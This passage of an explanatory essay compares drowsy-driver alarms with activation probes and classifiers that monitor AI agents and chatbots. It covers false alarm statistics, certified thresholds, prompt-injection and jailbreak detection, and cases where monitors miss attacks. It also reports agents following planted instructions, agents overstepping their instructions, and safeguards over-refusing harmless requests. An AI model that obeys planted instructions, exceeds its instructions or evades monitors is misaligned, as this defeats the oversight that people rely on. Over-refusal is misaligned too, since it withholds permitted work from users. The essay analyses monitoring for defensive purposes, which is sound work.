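Dingell has proposed an intermediate step for the American monitor. A bill introduced in December 2025 would have manufacturers put alcohol detection and driver monitoring systems into thousands of vehicles while work on the permanent rule continues. If those systems at first recorded their alarms without acting on them, as the truck device did in its silent phase, the agency could estimate how often they would have stopped a sober driver. The agency would still need independent evidence of who was sober, and it could not measure very low error rates quickly with a fleet of that size. Even if the systems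 raised no false alarms in 100,000 sober trips, their actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.003%, which would mean nearly 7 million false alarms a year across the country.

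## Turning a probe's score into an alarm for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading web pages, editing files and sending messages. A probe can score the agent's activations before each step, much as a truck's camera scores the driver's eyelids every few minutes. In October 2026 Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, published an audit of when such scores make a usable alarm. In all four settings, monitors that combined activations with text ranked cases fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96, but none met Gao's standard for an alarm.

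### Counting false alarms by the task

Test results usually give a false alarm rate per check. An operator needs the rate per task, because one false alarm at any step can halt the whole task. Suppose a harmless task involves n checks, each with a false alarm rate of p. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

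At 5% per check, the chance is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

A drowsiness monitor with a 1% false alarm rate in each three-minute window would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-hour shift, which contains 200 windows (1 − 0.99^200). Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.026% per window, or one in 3,900. The camera system in *Multi-Timescale Drowsiness Characterization Based on a Video of a Driver's Face* had a false alarm rate of 28% per check at its shortest timescale and 5% at its longest, even though the researchers had left out borderline cases.

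If each alarm is only a chime, the expected number of alarms is more informative than the chance of at least one. The driver with the 1% monitor would hear two false alarms per shift on average, which may be tolerable. Users cited in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) found a warning every 10 kilometres excessive, but that is about ten an hour at motorway speed.

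*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and an automated car, limits the number of false alarms per hour of driving. With a limit of one per hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of events, depending on the type.

### When checks are correlated

Real checks are seldom independent. If a driver's eyelids naturally sit low, a camera may misread them in every window. If one such driver in a fleet of 100 sets off a false alarm in all 200 windows of a shift and the other 99 set off none, the false alarm rate is still 1% per window and the average is still two per shift, but only 1% of shifts contain any.

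At the opposite extreme, no task gets more than one false alarm, and the chance per task is n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller). With ten checks at 5% each, a harmless task's chance of a false alarm can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Measuring the rate per check more precisely doesn't narrow this range.

Wang and Zhou (2026) give a real example in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Their model predicts, every quarter of a second, whether a driver using driver assistance is about to take back control as the car closes in on the one ahead. At one setting, its false alarm rate was 5.3% per check and 10.0% per episode of up to three seconds. Episodes averaged about nine checks, so the per-episode rate would have been 39% if the checks had been independent.

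When false alarms are correlated, any one task is less likely to have one, but they are concentrated among a few tasks or people. An average over the whole fleet does not show this concentration.

The threshold can be set without modeling the correlation, because a monitor raises at least one alarm in a task exactly when the highest score in that task exceeds the threshold. Gao kept only the highest score from each harmless case and set the threshold on those. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) do the same in *E-valuator*, a method for deciding when to stop an agent that is heading for a wrong answer. They also tried a simpler method, in which a second model estimates the chance of success after every step and the alarm goes off if the estimate ever drops below 40%. On one set of questions, this stopped 60% of the successful runs, although one might hope it would stop at most 40%.

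### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

If an operator sets the threshold using a sample of harmless tasks, those tasks may happen to have unusually low scores. Gao's method quantifies this risk without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. In the simplest version, the operator runs the monitor on some harmless tasks, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of these scores.

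Somewhere on the scale there is a score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks would exceed. The threshold is too low only if it lies below that score, which can happen only if every task in the sample does. Each task has a 95% chance of lying below it, so for the whole sample the chance is:

- 58 tasks: 0.95^58 = 5.1%
- 59 tasks: 0.95^59 = 4.8%

With 59 independent harmless tasks, then, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is no higher than 5%. With 58 the confidence falls just short. In general:

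tasks needed = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − limit), rounded up

A 10% limit needs 29 tasks, a 1% limit 299 and a 0.1% limit 2,995. (Sadhuka and colleagues use the same formula, and statisticians knew the result long before anyone monitored language models.)

A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. A plain cut-off at the top 5% of the 372 would have used roughly the nineteenth-highest, so the threshold certified to stay within the limit is higher and misses some real cases. In one of Gao's tests, a plain 10% cut-off on the activation monitor detected 81% of the real cases, but its false alarm rate was 11.4%. The certified threshold detected 78%, with a false alarm rate of 8.7%.

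The tasks must be independent, so twenty checks within one run count as one case, as do ten attempts at the same task. A company with a popular chatbot can collect 2,995 unrelated harmless conversations in moments, but someone testing an agent on one firm's software may struggle to find 59 independent tasks.

If there are too few cases, the method sets no threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is then zero, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success. This outcome isn't rare. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies a related method to probes that predict when a robot will fail, and that method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limit. Setting no threshold seems far better than setting one with a guarantee the data can't support.

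A certified threshold can still be useless. The calculation uses no real cases, so a monitor that scored everything at random would also get a certified threshold.

### Four tests

Gao tested monitors on four kinds of prediction. One used high-stakes conversations from the probe study by McKenzie and colleagues. In another, the monitor predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, before the model had written anything. The other two used agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. In AgentDojo, a public test environment, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-records software in a web browser, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at the task.

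In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor with one that used both the text and the activations. The table shows the change from the text monitor to the combined one. "Harmless" here means only that the predicted event did not happen.

| What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% limit | Detection rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message is high-stakes | 69 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 38% → 64% | 67% → 74% |
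| The model will refuse | 372 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 61% → 72% | 74% → 78% |
| The agent will follow a planted instruction | 100 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 5% → 3% | 58% → 58% |
| The agent will fail at its browser task | 23 | 0.85 → 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the top two rows at the 5% limit. On high-stakes messages, AUROC rose by 0.02 and detections rose by 26 percentage points, because most of the improvement was among the highest scores, where the threshold was. At the 10% limit, the gain on high-stakes messages was small enough to be due to chance.

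The gain on high-stakes messages is less impressive than it looks, because the text monitor there relied on simple word patterns. A language model reading the same messages would have been a stronger baseline. The refusal test is better evidence because its text monitor also used forecasts from a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and activations still added about 11 points at the 5% limit. Some of the test requests had appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points when Gao left those out.

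Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and neither monitor reached it. Gao acknowledges that the 80% figure is a matter of judgement. A first filter that takes little compute and catches 72% of cases with few false alarms could be well worth having if something else looked for the rest.

The browser test failed for lack of data. Although it produced 2,237 separate checks, the harmless cases available for setting the threshold came from only 23 task templates, too few even for a 10% limit.

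### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the audit's planted-instruction test, Gao ran each case ten times and recorded the monitor's reading just after the agent had read the planted instruction. The agent reached that point in 82 cases, and in 38 of them it did what the attacker wanted at least once.

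One monitor averaged the activations over everything the agent was given to read. Its AUROC across individual attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases, and at the 10% limit it caught four.

This is possible because a monitor's AUROC rises with every harmless attempt that scores below an unsafe one, including the many that score far below the threshold. Suppose 8% of harmless attempts score higher than every unsafe attempt, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe attempt. The AUROC is then exactly 0.92. But a threshold that only 5% of harmless attempts exceed has to lie within that top 8%, above all the unsafe attempts, so the monitor detects none of them. Gao's scores may not have had this exact pattern. Counting by case rather than by attempt also pushes the threshold higher.

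Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors that read a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). For one family of jailbreaks on a Llama model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 11% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them when the threshold was lowered slightly, which raised the false alarm rate to 7.6%, because the missed attacks had scored just below the original threshold.

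A developer who picks the monitor with the best AUROC may therefore pick the wrong one. In the refusal test, Gao retrained a probe specifically for false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but at the 10% limit it detected more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. Gao ran this experiment after the fact, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original probe.

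The zero comes from only 38 cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set beforehand, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Counting ten attempts as one case also lowered the monitors' measured detection rates. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit was 36% instead of 5%, and the combined monitor's was 14% instead of 3%, although only 14 unsafe cases were left. The ten-attempt figures are a concern for operators whose agents retry failed tasks, but agents that get a single try need a separate test.

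The test's definition of a false alarm is also debatable. Every monitored case contained a planted instruction, and an alarm counted as false if the agent ignored the instruction. Many operators would want to know about the attack anyway. Because the test had no cases without an attack, it is poor evidence of how often the monitors would interrupt ordinary work.

Still, Gao chose the layer, the monitors and the thresholds before running this test, and ran it only once. That makes the poor result more credible than a good result picked from many attempts. The result doesn't show how often activation monitors fail in general, since Gao did not choose the four settings at random, the agents all used one small model, and the monitors read only one layer of it.

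### What activations can add to the text

On planted instructions the activations added nothing, while on refusals they added a good deal. Gao's information argument, stated formally, helps to explain why both results are possible. If O is everything the model has read, A its activations and Y the outcome that the monitor is trying to predict, then:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The text determines the activations, so someone who already knows the text learns nothing more from the activations about the outcome the alarm is meant to predict. Any alarm rule based on activations is also a rule about the text, because one could compute the activations from the text and then apply the rule.

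The best rule for the text can be hard to find. Although the text already determines the activations, they save a monitor work because they contain the results of processing the model has already done. In Gao's measurements, saving one layer's activations added no noticeable delay when the agent handled one request at a time, and less than 0.1% when it handled eight. The text monitor, by contrast, needed forecasts from a model twice the size of the agent.

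A driver's eyelids, like brain waves, can provide information that a recording of the road doesn't contain. If two drivers take the same motorway on the same night, one after eight hours of sleep and the other after four, even perfect footage of the road would not show which had slept less, but a camera aimed at their faces might.

That contrast is sound within limits, but it may understate the value of activations. The ideal text rule has to be ideal for one particular model, because two models trained differently can read the same text and do different things, just as the two drivers differ because of their sleep. A text monitor that knows nothing of a model's training could therefore learn something from its activations that it could not work out from the text. The argument also fails if the text monitor sees less than the model does, such as the agent's actions but not the documents behind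 them. Most real monitors have at least one of these limitations, so the argument is less useful for predicting whether activations will improve a monitor than for interpreting an improvement. Such an improvement doesn't show that the probe has found a hidden intention.

### When the limit does not hold on new tasks

A certified threshold's guarantee covers only new tasks of the same kind as those used to set it. In the planted-instruction test, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for a 10% limit on false alarms, then tested the same agent and monitors on 75 new harmless cases with different user tasks. The activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of the new cases (19%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each raised them in 15 (20%). If the new cases had been of the same kind as the first 100, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

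Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem with chatbots. They set detectors to a 5% false alarm rate on prompts that people had written for a training collection, then tested them on prompts from real users. A linear probe's false alarm rate rose to between 12% and 20%, depending on the model, and another detector's rose to as much as 30%. Higher thresholds, set on real users' prompts, brought the rates back to around 5% but also reduced detections. On one model, the probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71%.

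Monitors that don't use activations have this problem too. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes an agent guardrail that compares pieces of text. It raised no false alarms in 192 harmless cases when the researchers set its threshold, but on new harmless tasks it flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's.

Drowsiness monitors have had similar problems. The steering formulas from Wierwille's laboratory worked on new drivers but failed once drivers had more reason to stay in lane. More recently, *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection* (Xie and Xiao, 2026) tested a camera system on four collections of driver videos. Its false alarm rate averaged 8% when the training and test videos came from the same collection and 15% when they came from different ones. Changes in lighting reduced its accuracy the most.

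One remedy is to run the monitor silently at first, as in the truck trial, and have the operator set the alarm threshold using the scores it records on real tasks. If very few of those tasks are harmful, the share that would have set off an alarm is close to the false alarm rate, so the operator can estimate that rate without labeling every task.

The operator should break the results down by type of task, as the truck researchers did by driver. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms in the planted-instruction test came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 3% overall. Two alarms are too few to prove that the monitor does worse on Slack tasks, but a team that worked mainly in Slack would want to know the rate for those tasks as well as the overall rate.

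A threshold for agents will probably go out of date sooner than one for drivers. Eyelids work much as they did when Wierwille measured them, but developers replace their models every few months, and each new version has different activations. Users also give agents new kinds of work, and attackers look for wording that gets past the monitor. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the monitor. A silent trial can measure false alarms on past tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch prompts written later to evade it.

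The audit also doesn't settle how many false alarms an operator should accept. As with systems that keep a car from starting, the answer depends on the consequences of each false alarm. Gao did not measure how much work it takes a person to review a flagged task, or how much is lost by blocking a harmless one, so the limits of 5% and 10% are only conventions.

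## Gemini's misuse probes and who checks their alarms

Google DeepMind had to decide how much a false alarm should count when it built probes to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. That may look like caring more about annoyed users than about attacks, but the weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the 50-to-5 weighting treats one missed attack as being about as bad as 1,000 false alarms:

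(5 × 9,999) ÷ 50 ≈ 1,000

In the published tests, the probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash for every token of the user's input, but not for the model's answer. If a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the service can intervene before the model replies.

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary programming requests and questions from security staff. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on harmless lookalikes, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

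### Finding a short request in a long text

A probe gives each token a score, and the designer has to choose how to combine the scores. Averaging them works badly on long texts. Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful request at 5 and every other token at −1, with a threshold of 0. A 200-token request then has very different effects in a short prompt and a long one:

- In 1,000 tokens: (200 × 5 − 800) ÷ 1,000 = 0.2, so the alarm goes off
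- In 900,000 tokens: (200 × 5 − 899,800) ÷ 900,000 ≈ −1.0, so it stays off

PERCLOS has the same weakness, since a few seconds of eye closure change the score less when it covers a longer window. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects, so a brief signal can be diluted far more.

Using the highest token score avoids dilution, but it gives a long text hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that averages the scores within each run of ten neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 8 among nine scoring −1 would average −0.1 and raise no alarm, while the harmful request would still score 5.

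The table shows how the designs did on long inputs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text as a comparison.

| How the monitor combines scores | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
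| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers had trained all these probes, and set their thresholds, on shorter inputs. Training on long inputs also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it arrived at similar designs.

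On short inputs, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of attacks. The probe raised more false alarms on ordinary coding requests (0.7% versus 0.3%) but fewer on the harmless security questions (6.7% versus 14.1%). Determined users can still get past such probes.

Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their probe outperformed every language model they tried, but their results table gives it a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error are wide, so it is fairer to call the probes comparable to the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

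A false alarm rate of 0.7% is still high for a service with so many harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

### Adding a second check

Such a probe is more useful in a cascade. It checks everything and passes some cases to a larger model, which is slower and uses more compute but is often more accurate.

Suppose a service receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The probe has a low threshold, so it flags 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. The larger model flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. This version of a cascade blocks a request only if both flag it.

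| | Probe alone | Larger model alone | Probe, then larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 950 | 900 | 855 |
| False alarms | 499,950 | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 0.9% | 15% |
| Requests the larger model reads | 0 | 10 million | 500,900 |

The cascade costs about a twentieth as much as running the larger model on everything and has far higher precision, but it misses 145 attacks instead of 50 or 100.

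The gain in precision depends heavily on the assumption that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. A harmless question about hacking may mislead both. If the larger model wrongly flagged 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 50,000 false alarms would remain and precision would fall to 1.7%.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the rest to a larger model. In tests, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It did best when the probe passed on about 8% of requests. Passing on more made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right about some requests with very high or low scores that Flash got wrong. But most of these differences were within the margin of error.

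### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues had already found that a probe and a language model could do better together than either did alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. This is good evidence that they made different mistakes. The probe alone had a detection rate of only 43% at a 1% false alarm rate, but its detection rate was far higher at false alarm rates of 20 to 40%, which may be acceptable in a first filter.

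Their cascade sent the larger model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was probably near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In real use, where nearly all conversations may be harmless, the median conversation would be an ordinary one. The same rule would then send the larger model many conversations that could reasonably be cleared on the probe's score alone, so an operator would need a different rule.

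The best way to combine token scores also differed from the one in Gemini. Probes that used the whole conversation did best overall, while those that relied on the highest token score did well mainly on one set of medical dialogues. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context spread throughout it, whereas a request for a cyberattack may take up a few lines of a huge file. A developer can't assume a design that works for one target will work for another.

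McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on conversations written by GPT-4o. Adding 32 labelled examples like the data it would be tested on improved its average AUROC, and with more examples the probe outperformed the best language model that had received only instructions. The artificial conversations still helped with 256 new examples. Labelling 32 examples is quick, but half of them had to be high-stakes, and a company monitoring for something very rare might struggle to find 16 real cases.

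### Refusal rates on Claude's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as Claude writes, so it can respond to the answer as well as the request. Like the Gemini probe, it averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray token is less likely to cause a false alarm. If the score is high enough, a second model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the second model at 45%.

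Anthropic tested this cascade in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The cascade ran alongside the service without affecting users, much like the silent phase of the truck trial. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the cascade flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade added about 1% in computation.

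The announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some real attacks. The announcement also describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system, whose published rate was 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of traffic when they measured it, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions without probes refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The probe's clearest benefit was therefore that it needed little compute. Used alone, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists might have received a disproportionate share of false alarms.

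Anthropic later accepted many more false alarms. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks. The figure also can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because at that rate a session of 100 unrelated queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* connects Fable's filters to Anthropic's published classifier research, but the session figure covers all the safeguards, not just a probe.

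Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. After outside researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often.

The company has since narrowed the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology alarms by about 85%. With the September release of Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic also began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked, so the drop doesn't mean the classifiers became 60% more accurate. In the new model's system card,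 which describes its safety tests, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models.

An alarm on Fable usually sends the request to a weaker Claude model, which does less harm than refusing to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap only roughly indicates what users lose.

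### Who answers the alarm

In these systems, software usually responds first by blocking a request or passing it to another model, and people may review some cases later. Under an arrangement for businesses that Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, the customer keeps the data and by default does any human review. The customer's reviewer may know that a flagged colleague works in security and had a good reason for the request, but may also trust a colleague too readily.

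We found no study that measures how people respond to alarms from activation monitors. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. The type of action triggers these prompts, not an activation monitor, so they appear whether or not anything seems wrong.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue". A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. This is weak evidence of how well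 they spot danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, a prompt asked the tester to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, which the company wanted to use instead of the prompts, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

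Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue would produce this kind of decline, which the truck trial could not show. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its automated check was better. Still, the gap to be explained is very large. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers caught only six that the check had allowed.

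### Turning off the prompts

Many Claude Code users avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some or all shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In all, 62% had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A Claude Code rule stays in force until the user changes it, whereas European drowsiness warnings come back on the next time the car starts.

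Anthropic responded by asking people less often. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews the actions that the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second check cut the false alarm rate on employees' ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

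When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. It goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps most false alarms away from people, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether users pay more attention to these rarer requests. The company still recommends manual review of actions that could seriously affect live systems.

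In auto mode, a separate probe screens web pages, files and other material for planted instructions. Anthropic does not specify whether this probe reads activations. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text before the agent reads it. Like a drowsy driver's alarm, this warning goes to the party whose judgement is in doubt. Auto mode's other monitor guards against the agent ignoring the warning by checking the agent's next action without access to the material that may have misled it.

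## When to warn a drowsy driver

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. A driver who hears an alarm half an hour before dozing off can choose where to stop, but once the wheels are crossing the lane line, the driver can only steer back. An early alarm will often seem wrong, though, because most people who blink slowly at the wheel at midnight get home without incident.

Suppose 100 drivers show the first signs of sleepiness, and 10 of them would drift out of their lane within the hour. A monitor that warns all 100 gives everyone time to reach a rest area, but 90 would have stayed in their lane anyway. A monitor that warns drivers only after their eyes have been shut for a second or more might warn 9 of the 10 and only 3 others. Its precision in predicting drifts is 75% instead of 10%, but it leaves drivers only a few seconds to respond.

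Real monitors can give about that little warning. *Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures* (2017) describes a simulator experiment in which software inferred drowsiness from steering. In earlier research, the software could predict a drowsy driver's lane departure six seconds ahead. At the simulated motorway's limit of 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 190 metres in that time. Reaching a rest area takes far longer. *Electroencephalogram-Based Approaches for Driver Drowsiness Detection and Management* assumes that rest areas are 20 kilometres apart and cars travel at 80 kilometres an hour. It concludes that a warning needs to keep a driver alert for 25 minutes, but the correct figure is 15 minutes, since 20 ÷ 80 is a quarter of an hour.

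Sleepiness ratings give some idea of how long a monitor can wait before warning a driver. Watling, Åkerstedt and colleagues studied 36 shift workers who drove a simulator after a night's work, in *Do repeated rumble strip hits improve driver alertness?* The road had rumble strips, grooves that make a car shake and roar when it leaves its lane. Few of the hits came at KSS ratings of 5 to 7, more at 8, and the most at 9. The drivers spent much of their time at 8 or 9, so these shares don't measure the risk at each rating. Even so, the warning that the European rule requires at 8 may come when some drivers are already veering out of their lane.

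### One warning or three

The 2017 experiment compared a single warning with one that became more urgent in stages. The 72 drivers were aged 21 to 32 and had been awake since 7 a.m. Each drove a 45-minute route on two nights, once between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. and once between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. Forty-eight drivers received warnings and 24 did not.

The single warning was a coffee-cup icon with a two-tone chime, a double pulse in the seat, or both. The staged warning began with one beep or pulse. If the software still judged the driver drowsy a minute later, the two-tone chime or double pulse followed, and a minute after that came a loud beep or a vibration that repeated for about three seconds. (Tesla's reminders to pay attention also escalate.)

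Drivers who received warnings had fewer drowsy lane departures than those who did not, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The warned drivers also wandered less within the lane, and this result was much clearer (p = 0.006). Staged warnings led to fewer drowsy lane departures than single ones, mainly in the early-morning drives, when people were sleepiest. Sound and vibration worked about equally well.

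The warnings did not reduce lane departures by drivers who looked alert, so they probably did more than make everyone drive carefully. But the 24 unwarned drivers came from an earlier round of data collection, which weakens the comparison with them. The last stage was also louder than the single warning, so loudness may explain why the staged warnings worked better. *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Gasper and colleagues, 2026), a reissue of the full 2022 report on the experiment, adds that warned drivers also kept a steadier speed.

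In principle, staged warnings ease the timing problem, because a quiet early beep does little harm if it is false, and the system can hold the loud alarm until the evidence is stronger. But the experiment did not test this. Both versions started warning drivers at the same drowsiness threshold, so the staged one gave no earlier notice.

### Four hours on the road

A sleepy driver may be able to get through a 45-minute trip. *In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) studied longer trips. In the experiment, 72 men aged 21 to 30 drove a simulator for up to four hours, starting at 2 a.m., and could stop at rest areas to nap, walk around or drink coffee.

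The researchers gave the men a reason to keep going. They said that each man would lose $85 if he crashed or left the road, but would earn a dollar for every minute he finished under four hours, up to $50. Driving at the speed limit without stopping would earn about $37, so a half-hour nap would cost most of the bonus. (In the end, everyone got the same payment.)

One group of 24 had no warnings. Another had a lane departure warning, which went off when the car came within 12 inches of a lane line and the driver hadn't signalled. The third group had this warning plus a drowsiness notice. A scale on the dashboard showed the driver's estimated attention, and when the estimate was low, the car displayed a coffee-cup icon, played a sound and showed a written suggestion to take a break until the driver pressed a button.

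| Average | No warnings | Lane warning only | Lane warning and drowsiness notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per hour | 16.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| PERCLOS in the minute before a departure | 14% | 19% | 8% |
| Time to steady the car after a departure | 11.2 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Breaks per drive | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The group that got both warnings and the group that got only the lane warning left their lane almost equally often. Gaspar and colleagues conclude that only the combination reduced lane departures, but this overstates a tiny difference between p-values of 0.049 and 0.061, which fall on either side of the cut-off. PERCLOS, the eyelid score, is better evidence that the drowsiness notice added a benefit, since it was lower before lane departures only in the group that received the notice. But in the minute before each rest area, when the men had to decide whether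 to stop, PERCLOS did not differ significantly between the groups.

Neither kind of warning significantly changed how often the men stopped, how early they stopped or how long they rested. Only 4 of the 24 who received the drowsiness notice said it had changed their driving, and two of them said it had prompted them to rest. Another had begun to rely on it to judge whether he was too drowsy to continue. Most kept driving, like the drivers in the American truck trial. Even with both warnings, they left their lane about once every ten minutes.

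Better information alone might not persuade such drivers to stop. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives* (2023) describes a simulator study of 90 people who passed a rest area about every 20 minutes. When they rated their drowsiness as low, 75% of them were moderately or highly drowsy according to an eyelid measure, a mistake that a monitor could correct. But when people rated themselves as extremely drowsy and had the chance to stop, more than 75% kept driving, even though they already knew what a monitor would have detected. They too expected extra money for finishing quickly, so the exact figure may not apply on real roads.

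### A gauge instead of an alarm

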